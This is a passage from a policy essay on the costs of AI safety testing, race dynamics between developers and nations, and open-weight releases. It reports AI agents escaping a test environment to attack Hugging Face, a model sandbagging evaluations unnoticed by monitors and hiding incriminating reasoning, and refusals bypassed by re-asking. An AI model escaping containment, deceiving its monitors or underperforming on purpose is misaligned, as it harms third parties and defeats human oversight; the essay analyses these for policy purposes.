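If testing stops work on the next model, the delays accumulate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. If testing halted all work for 30 days in every such cycle, each cycle would take 105 days and progress would slow by 29 percent, leaving the company more than three months behind after a year. This is a worst case, since developers work on several models at once. But a fixed test still burdens a company more if it releases often, which is why a legislature might require the full test only for models that differ substantially from earlier ones.

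Task length is a poor measure of value, so we can repeat the calculation in money. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model is worth $100 million a month more to its users than the model it replaces. A delay of 6 to 30 days then costs them $20 million to $100 million. If a serious failure would do $2 billion of damage, the test is worth a 6-day delay when it lowers the chance of such a failure by at least 1 percentage point, and a 30-day delay when it lowers it by at least 5.

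Supporters and opponents of testing could probably agree on the length of the delay to within a few weeks. They disagree much more about how bad a failure could be and how often a test would prevent one. Someone who thinks a model could help start a pandemic will estimate the damage at far more than $2 billion, so for them even a tiny reduction in risk will justify the test.

### The July 2026 break-in

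In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. California alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. California also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their own findings in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

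The break-in also caused delays. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. The company must also pay to defend the lawsuit, and Hugging Face had to deal with the attack. Anyone who counts days lost to safety rules should also count days lost to accidents. This accident delayed at least some projects by about half as long as the 30-day test in the example would, even if none of the test overlapped with other work.

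A law requiring tests before release would not have prevented this, because the agents escaped during a test. Preventing it would have required rules on how companies contain and monitor unreleased models. SB 53 includes some rules of this kind. It requires a large developer's safety framework to cover cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally, as the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses notes. The developer must follow the framework but can choose which precautions to put in it.

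The missing precaution may have required little time or money. OpenAI ran tests after the attack and concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped it. That conclusion deserves some caution because OpenAI was judging its own products in hindsight. Testers sometimes have a good reason to switch safeguards off, to learn what a model can do without them, but they can still isolate the model and watch it closely.

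The case also shows why a developer left to itself may test too little. Delay hurts the developer and its customers, but much of the damage from a failure falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) similarly argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

### The case against mandatory testing

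A critic can accept all of this and still oppose a legal duty to test, first because the tests may be poor. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking ability, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the benchmark's material in training, and built a new version of the benchmark with more recent flaws. If a law had required the old version, companies would now be paying to run a test that gives them very little information.

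This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law. It is weaker against a general duty to test with current methods, because a regulator can update the methods. Immature tests also revealed enough problems with GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI abandoned the model.

The worry about false assurance is more serious. Newsom raised it when he vetoed SB 1047, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security". OpenAI found that when testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on an evaluation, it could do so without its monitors noticing. The model was also less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating reasoning where monitors could read it. *GPT 6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for the model, argues that some of the report's claims about alignment are unjustified, and that behaviour OpenAI presents as good news may be a warning sign.

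A failed test is therefore much better evidence than a passed one. Regulators can allow for this by using tests only to block models, never to certify them as safe. It is uncertain whether people would respect this distinction, and nobody seems to have measured how much more risk they take with a model that has passed. The problem is worse when companies publish safety plans without testing. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for requiring companies to disclose their plans without anyone verifying that they follow them.

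An audit rule that applied to everyone would burden small firms most, because much of the cost of an audit is fixed. A $2 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in sales 0.4 percent of its revenue, but a company with $10 million in sales 20 percent. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by using a computing threshold that few models pass. The law firm Kilpatrick (2025) cites a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that only about ten models would pass it by 2026, though the number would then grow quickly. SB 53's sponsors slightly overstated the case when they claimed that it put no burden on smaller companies, since a developer with modest revenue still has to publish a report if it passes the threshold.

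The objection is stronger against the EU's duties for high-risk systems, which depend on what a system does and apply even to small companies, though these get some concessions.

Delayed medical and scientific gains could outweigh everything else. Suppose a new model leads to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year. If a 30-day test makes the treatment arrive 30 days later, about 820 more people die. Studies of drug approval after 1962 suggest that such losses can happen.

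But the figure is right only if every later step also moves by 30 days. A new drug still needs years of trials, and if hospitals can't recruit patients any faster, a model that arrives a month earlier may save no time. The loss from a delay is likely to be greater where a model's answers are useful immediately, such as in helping doctors diagnose rare diseases.

A legislature can also reduce the loss by letting vetted researchers use a model while testing continues. OpenAI similarly offered Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to people who defend computer systems. Vetting would have to be strict in medicine because a model that helps design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen.

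### Audits and bills in Washington

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Hiring an auditor is much easier than passing an audit, but these companies would still find it hard to argue that the yearly audits California dropped from SB 53, which would have begun in 2030, were too much to ask.

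Three proposals in Congress go further. None had become law by early December, when Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would cause very different delays.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so most of its cost would probably come from evaluations and from any model the government blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The delay would depend on how quickly officials decided, and an understaffed regulator could take much longer than 30 days. A deadline for each decision would limit that risk but lead to some rushed decisions.

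The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could start work before a model was finished, which would raise *s* and shorten the delay. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A developer that expected to pay for the next incident like the Hugging Face one would have a financial reason to test carefully, even before release, when most testing rules do not yet apply.

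## The AI race: testing the claim that others will go ahead anyway

A developer can accept that a month of safety testing is a small burden and still refuse to do it alone, on the grounds that its competitors won't wait. Governments reason the same way about other governments. Testing these rivalry claims requires evidence about what the rivals plan to do and how their plans would change if the party making the claim held back.

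### The claim at its strongest

Anthropic made the best-known promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

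Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a strong form of the claim because it appeals to safety rather than profit. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the policy concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

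When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It also feared that some safeguards in the old policy would be impossible for one company to achieve, and cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". This claim of impossibility could be true even if Anthropic had no competitors.

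Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind would see a pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Staff felt great pressure to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a line, because declaring that it had could have forced a very damaging pause. That is a real problem, but another remedy would be to let outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the line.

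Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, made a similar argument about governments in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. In his view, racing now could give the United States a comfortable lead, which would protect the country and let it slow down later to work on safety at the most dangerous stage.

### The criticism of Anthropic

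Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader calls the policy change a broken promise that people had relied on when choosing careers. Another objects that Anthropic treats political will as fixed, although leading developers help create it by telling the public whether a pause is possible. A defender replies that the new policy's risk reports and outside reviews are meant to build support for laws.

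The criticism grew in November. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories and report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it listed its shares the day after the statement appeared. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories include people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they can hardly agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

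Anthropic announced the February change in a public post, so "quietly" is the wrong word. But the company did give up its promise to pause alone, and it profits from continuing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered a different critic in October by describing the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which building responsibly at the frontier raises standards for others, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence for this. But other companies may also copy Anthropic's decision to withdraw a promise.

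### How a race can make careful teams take risks

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) built a mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has some skill, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing.

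Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the stronger team leads by a gap *g*. The weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level more than *g* below the leader's, which is worth just under *s* − *g* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The weaker team will therefore cut corners to win if

*s* − *g* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, or *s* > *g*/*e*.

To stay in front, the leader has to limit its safety level to *g*/*e*. If the gap *g* is 0.2 and neither team sees any value in the other's success (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If *e* is 0.5, the chance falls to 60 percent. A leader whose gap is at least as large as *e* can be completely safe and still stay in front.

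More teams and more information can each increase the chance of disaster. The table gives the average chance of disaster when *e* is 1 and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% |

With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by being careless and needs to move faster. Information about rivals' progress is dangerous because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win, and the leader responds by reducing its own safety too.

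In this model, information means knowledge of the teams' skill. Teams choose their safety levels at the same time and can't check each other's choices. Publishing how capable an AI system is could therefore make a race more dangerous, while letting rivals inspect each other's safeguards could make it safer.

The model has one finish line and one prize, whereas real companies release many AI systems and can lose customers after an accident. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a game with many rounds, in which teams earn money along the way and a disaster harms only those who took risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but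 raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied.

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to play unsafe just after their opponent had. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, but that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The participants weren't running AI companies, so the experiment is only modest evidence that people respond to what a rival does and not just to the danger.

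### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell of the table below, the first number is how good the outcome is for us and the second is how good it is for our rival.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is better for us whatever the rival does. It gets us 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back.

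Now suppose that winning alone is less attractive than holding back together, perhaps because a rushed AI might harm even the winner.

| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| We race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but can each catch a hare alone. Here we want to hold back if the rival holds back and race if the rival races. With these numbers, holding back is better if we think the rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back.

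The two games need different remedies. In a stag hunt, good evidence that the other side is holding back is enough, because neither side then wants to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence makes cheating tempting, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 2 for racing would be enough here, because racing would then be worth 2 instead of 4 if the other side holds back, and −1 instead of 1 if it races. Rivals who expect to meet many times can also punish each other for racing by racing in the next round.

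Karnofsky argues that because some competitors would take advantage of a pause, today's situation doesn't fit a prisoner's dilemma. But a competitor in a prisoner's dilemma would do that too. The situation differs from a prisoner's dilemma only if the competitor would rather everyone raced than everyone held back. In that case there is no deal to make, and only new evidence of danger, a law or a shortage of chips would stop the competitor.

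The game the players are in depends largely on how dangerous they think a rushed AI would be. A serious accident could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by making winning the race look less attractive. The players may also disagree about the danger, so that one is willing to hold back if its rival does, while the rival would race regardless.

### When to hold back alone

A company or country that is considering a pause needs to estimate five things. Let *f* be the chance that the rival follows and pauses too. Let *H* be the harm avoided if both pause, and *h* the harm avoided if only we do, in each case after subtracting the benefits that people have to wait for. If we pause alone, let *m* be the resulting increase in the chance that the rival gets there first, and *D* the extra harm if it does. Pausing is worthwhile if

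*f* × *H* + (1 − *f*) × *h* > (1 − *f*) × *m* × *D*.

The left side is the harm we expect to avoid, and the right side is the harm we expect from losing our lead. Here are two invented examples, with harm in billions of dollars.

| | Comfortable lead | Nearly level |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival follows (*f*) | 20% | 20% |
| Harm avoided if both pause (*H*) | 30 | 30 |
| Harm avoided if only we pause (*h*) | 10 | 10 |
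| Added chance that the rival gets there first (*m*) | 5% | 40% |
| Extra harm if it does (*D*) | 100 | 100 |
| Expected harm avoided | 14 | 14 |
| Expected harm from losing the lead | 4 | 32 |
| Pause? | Yes | No |

Only *m* differs between the two columns. With a comfortable lead, pausing is right even if the rival is certain to continue. When the two sides are nearly level, pausing is right only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to pause too. The claim that "they won't stop" therefore doesn't settle whether to pause.

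People who make rivalry claims tend to assume that *D* is large. If the likely new leader is about as careful as we are, *D* may be close to zero. In the second column, reducing *D* from 100 to 20 makes pausing the better choice. Anthropic's argument about developers with the weakest protections therefore needs evidence that one of them, rather than OpenAI or Google, would take the lead.

But *h* can also be small, because holding back a dangerous model achieves little if a rival releases an equally dangerous one three weeks later. And *f* falls quickly as the number of rivals grows. If each of five rivals has an independent 80 percent chance of following, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent.

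### How close China is

When the argument is about countries, *m* depends mainly on the size of the American lead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). These comparisons leave out models that the companies have not released.

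A single 30-day test would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead. If a 30-day halt followed every 75 days of work, as in the worst case for testing, each 105-day cycle would use up 30 days of the lead, which would last about two years. Those figures assume that China's speed doesn't depend on America's, but it probably does to some extent. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of training cheaper models on Claude's outputs on an "industrial scale". If that is true, an American company that delayed a release would also delay some of its imitators.

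China is trying to build advanced AI, but it is less clear that its government is racing to superintelligence. A national plan from 2017 aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 concentrates on getting factories, hospitals and public services to use AI. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing over three years, and its chief executive named superintelligence as the goal. The founder of DeepSeek has said the company is pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

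Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. This comparison overstates the difference in effort because it leaves out much of governments' and large companies' own spending.

Chips are the clearest obstacle for China. The most advanced AI chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, and the United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Washington has since changed the rules several times, and it tightened them again just before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). So whether China can build advanced AI depends partly on American policy. The restrictions also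 encourage China to develop its own chips, which would make the restrictions less effective over time.

The evidence suggests that the competition is real and that the United States leads by months. That lead puts the country nearer the first column of the example than the second for a short test, but not for a year-long pause.

American companies are often much closer to each other than to China. The second column may be realistic for them, but Congress can require all of them to wait. When a company says it can't hold back because its American competitors won't, that is a good argument for a law that binds them all.

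### What the two presidents agreed

Talks between the US and Chinese governments are the best direct evidence on whether either would follow the other. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

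In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

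None of these agreements slows anyone down. An incident channel could still be valuable, because it might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Xi's appeal is weak evidence that China would hold back, since a country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down. Trump's speech is slightly stronger evidence about the United States, and a Chinese official who opposed restraint could quote it to show that the Americans will go ahead anyway.

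### State laws and the lead over China

In American politics, the rivalry claim has most often been used against state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that the push to override state laws had revived later that year. In November 2025 Trump called for one federal standard instead of 50 state ones, arguing that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race". The following month he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

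This argument combines two complaints, that the rules differ and that they are too strict. Differing rules cause duplicated work, but one national rule would solve that even if it were as strict as California's. To show that the rules are too strict, someone would need to estimate how many months of delay they cause and compare that with the lead. California's SB 53 is aimed at frontier models, but it is hard to see how publishing and following a safety plan could cause a seven-month delay.

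Many other state laws have almost nothing to do with the race. Tennessee protects singers from unauthorised copies of their voices, and Illinois restricts the use of chatbots as therapists. Repealing these laws would not help anyone train a better model. Chinese companies also face rules at home, where regulators require security assessments for many public chatbots. The argument would be much stronger against a future state law that required months of approval before each release, particularly if it stopped companies from training the next model while they waited.

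### Whether race talk creates the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. It makes rivals less willing to share safety work and can persuade them to start racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argued that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to superintelligence, and that policies based on the belief in such a race could cause one.

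The mechanism is plausible. The Soviet Union built biological weapons partly because it wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat, and the players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han copied each other's risky choices. It is much harder to show that talk of a race caused what has happened since. Chinese companies also want customers and prestige, and they would probably have tried to match ChatGPT even if no American politician had mentioned a race.

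People who think the race is real can point to Kimi K3, Alibaba's spending and the stated aims of Chinese executives. That evidence is stronger in 2026 than when Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, but it doesn't refute the warning of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which would also end in a real race. Softer language might have helped before China committed itself. Now that large companies on both sides have spent tens of billions of dollars, it is unlikely to be enough unless each side can check what the other is doing.

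### Verification and conditional promises

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, proposed building such checks. The company would expect to slow down or pause if they existed and other leading developers verifiably did the same. The next month Anthropic and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) observes that both companies warned about the speed of AI in the same fortnight that they released stronger models and filed to sell shares. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, but so would companies that wanted credit for caution without slowing down.

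Favaro and Clark admit that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To get round this, Yonadav Shavit (2023) suggested in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on, and that inspectors check these copies against the developer's own record of its training. Governments would also track who owned the chips. This is more feasible than it sounds because so few factories can make advanced chips, but chips already sold would be difficult to include. The scheme would also miss progress that needs little computing power.

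A conditional promise is simpler to arrange. Anthropic's current policy contains two that require delay, both for models that could dramatically speed up research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

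These promises match the calculation above, since the first covers a small *m* and the second covers a high *f*. They leave out the case where several companies are nearly level and at least one is careless, when a delay would be hardest and perhaps most useful. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions apply. If every company adopted the second promise, each could wait for the others to become safe first.

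Treaties deal with that problem by taking effect only when enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, required at least 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption, so no country had to go first. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join less profitable. An AI agreement could work similarly. An outside auditor would confirm that each company had met the conditions, and companies that had not would face limits on buying chips.

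Developers covered by such an agreement could no longer argue that others will go ahead anyway. A company that still refused to hold back would have to argue that its model was safe enough to release, or that the benefits were worth the risk. A company that is sincere about the rivalry claim should therefore be willing to say in advance which competitors would have to stop and what evidence would convince it that they had.

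## Open weights: two opposed claims of necessity

In the dispute over open weights, both sides argue from necessity. Some people argue that research, competition and national influence require published weights, so limits on release must give way. Others argue that the freedom to publish must yield because safety requires private weights.

The dispute flared up in July 2026, when reports emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days later, Nvidia and 24 other companies published an open letter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that it had 235 signatories by August, including OpenAI. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), warns that premature restrictions could stifle competition or drive innovation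 overseas. An article from the think tank Brookings goes further, calling policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI.

On the other side, Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", as quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The strictest versions of the two arguments are given in full below.

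| Premise | Progress requires open weights | Safety requires closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The goal is worth having | Research, competition and national influence | Protection from attacks that AI makes easier |
| 2. There is no other way to reach it | Access through a developer, or to an older open model, is not enough | No published model can be safe enough |
| 3. The obstacle is real | Limits on release would stop companies publishing useful models | Publication would give criminals something they can't get elsewhere |
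| 4. The goal is worth the loss | Losing the benefits is worse than the added misuse | The added misuse is worse than losing the benefits |

Both versions of the second premise could be true at once, in which case people would have to choose between the two goals. If either is false, a compromise may be possible.

### What needs published weights

One substitute for publishing a model's weights is structured access. The developer keeps the weights but lets approved outsiders do more than ordinary customers can, such as observe the model's internal activity or train it further. Another substitute is an older or smaller model whose weights are already public.

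| Use | Would structured access serve? | Would an older or smaller open model serve? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | Partly, if the developer admits critics | For developing methods, but not for studying the newest models |
| Fine-tuning studies | Partly, on the developer's terms | Mostly |
| AI agents' safety experiments | Probably | Yes |
| Private deployment | Sometimes | Often, for routine work |
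| Defence against hackers | Yes, for defenders the developer approves | Only against weaker attackers |

Interpretability researchers examine and alter what happens inside a model to try to work out how it produces its answers. They need the weights, but the weights don't have to be public, since Anthropic's staff study Claude this way. Publication lets outsiders do the work without asking permission and repeat it years later. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which makes experiments on those models impossible to reproduce.

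In fine-tuning studies, researchers train a finished model further, often to see whether its safeguards still work. Some developers let customers pay to fine-tune closed models, but the developers decide what those customers may do. Even with published weights, researchers who want to know how training data affects a model's behaviour also need the data, which few developers release.

In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents needed models they could retrain repeatedly, but small ones were enough. Anthropic could have used small private models, though outsiders would then have found the results harder to check.

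Hospitals, banks and law firms may want to run a model on their own computers so that they don't have to send confidential records to another company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses of open models. A developer can promise by contract not to keep a customer's data, but some customers can't accept a promise as sufficient protection. Many of these customers could do their routine work with last year's model.

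Defence against hackers is the use of open models that is hardest to replace. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. The model was about a month old, and an older one might have been less useful. A stronger closed model might have worked better, but only if its developer had granted access in time and the model had not refused to handle attack code.

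### Price and national influence

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the prices of open and closed models. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures use advertised prices, which may not reflect what the computing costs.

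A cheap closed model would also put pressure on prices. But when the weights are public, any company with enough computers can sell access, so the developer can't easily raise the price later. Customers also know that nobody can change or withdraw the model they depend on.

The best evidence on national influence comes from an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, described in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Of 40 language-model projects that disclose how they work, 19 build on an existing open model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both. Many governments therefore do build on whatever open models are available, and at present those are mostly Chinese. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, finds that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models dominate worldwide use of open weights.

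American companies that want this influence need open models good enough to compete with DeepSeek and Qwen, but they don't need to publish their best ones. Most of the research and private uses above don't require the best models either. The claim that progress requires some good open models is therefore fairly strong, but the claim that it requires publishing every frontier model immediately is weak.

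### How far open models lag behind

How much people lose by relying on open models depends on how far these trail closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of this gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also tested the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and found its general ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

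| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| AISI, for models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The true gap in general ability may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can make an open model look worse than it is.

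A short lag weakens both arguments. Someone who has to use an open model is only several months behind, so the newest weights are seldom essential. Similarly, keeping American weights private delays criminals by only about that long if somebody else publishes a comparable model. AISI thinks the delay is still valuable because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix weaknesses.

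### Marginal risk, step by step

The argument for closed weights needs evidence about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools and models. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it and found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined left at least one step incomplete.

Here is how the steps apply to one kind of hacking. When programmers fix a security flaw in a browser, they sometimes publish the corrected code before users receive the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the correction and attack people who haven't updated.

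1. *Identify the threat.* The attackers could be criminals with some money but few experts.
2. *Estimate the existing risk.* Skilled people could already do this by hand, so open models didn't create the threat.
3. *List the existing defences.* Browsers update themselves, usually quickly. Developers of closed models can also watch for this kind of use and ban the customer.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned unshipped Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI found that safeguards hardly got in the way of its own tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but asking again a few times was enough.
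5. *Ask how easily people can defend against it.* Browser makers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and could use the same models to find flaws first.
6. *State the uncertainties.* Epoch AI's experiment demonstrates what an attacker could do, but not how many attackers will do it. The answer also assumes that defenders act on the warning.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk through the automated search for software flaws, and they knew of no case in which criminals had used the models this way. Newer evidence suggests that the added risk from hacking is no longer low. It is probably still manageable for software that updates itself, but hospitals and factories often run old software that nobody updates promptly.

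The answer differs for fake sexual images of real people. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk there, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person. Many of these models run on a laptop or a phone and are already widely available, so keeping future weights private would do little to reduce this harm. Kapoor and colleagues recommend acting against the models adapted for this purpose and the sites that spread the images.

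In biology, the fifth step causes the most concern. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Nvidia and its co-signatories expect open models to strengthen defenders, but their main examples come from software, where a fix can take days.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The measured risk also depends on the baseline. If each of ten releases adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they add ten. Regulators can avoid this by also measuring the risk added since a fixed date, such as the start of 2024. Benefits depend on the baseline too, because a new open model adds only what existing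 ones can't already do.

### Why release changes the burden of proof

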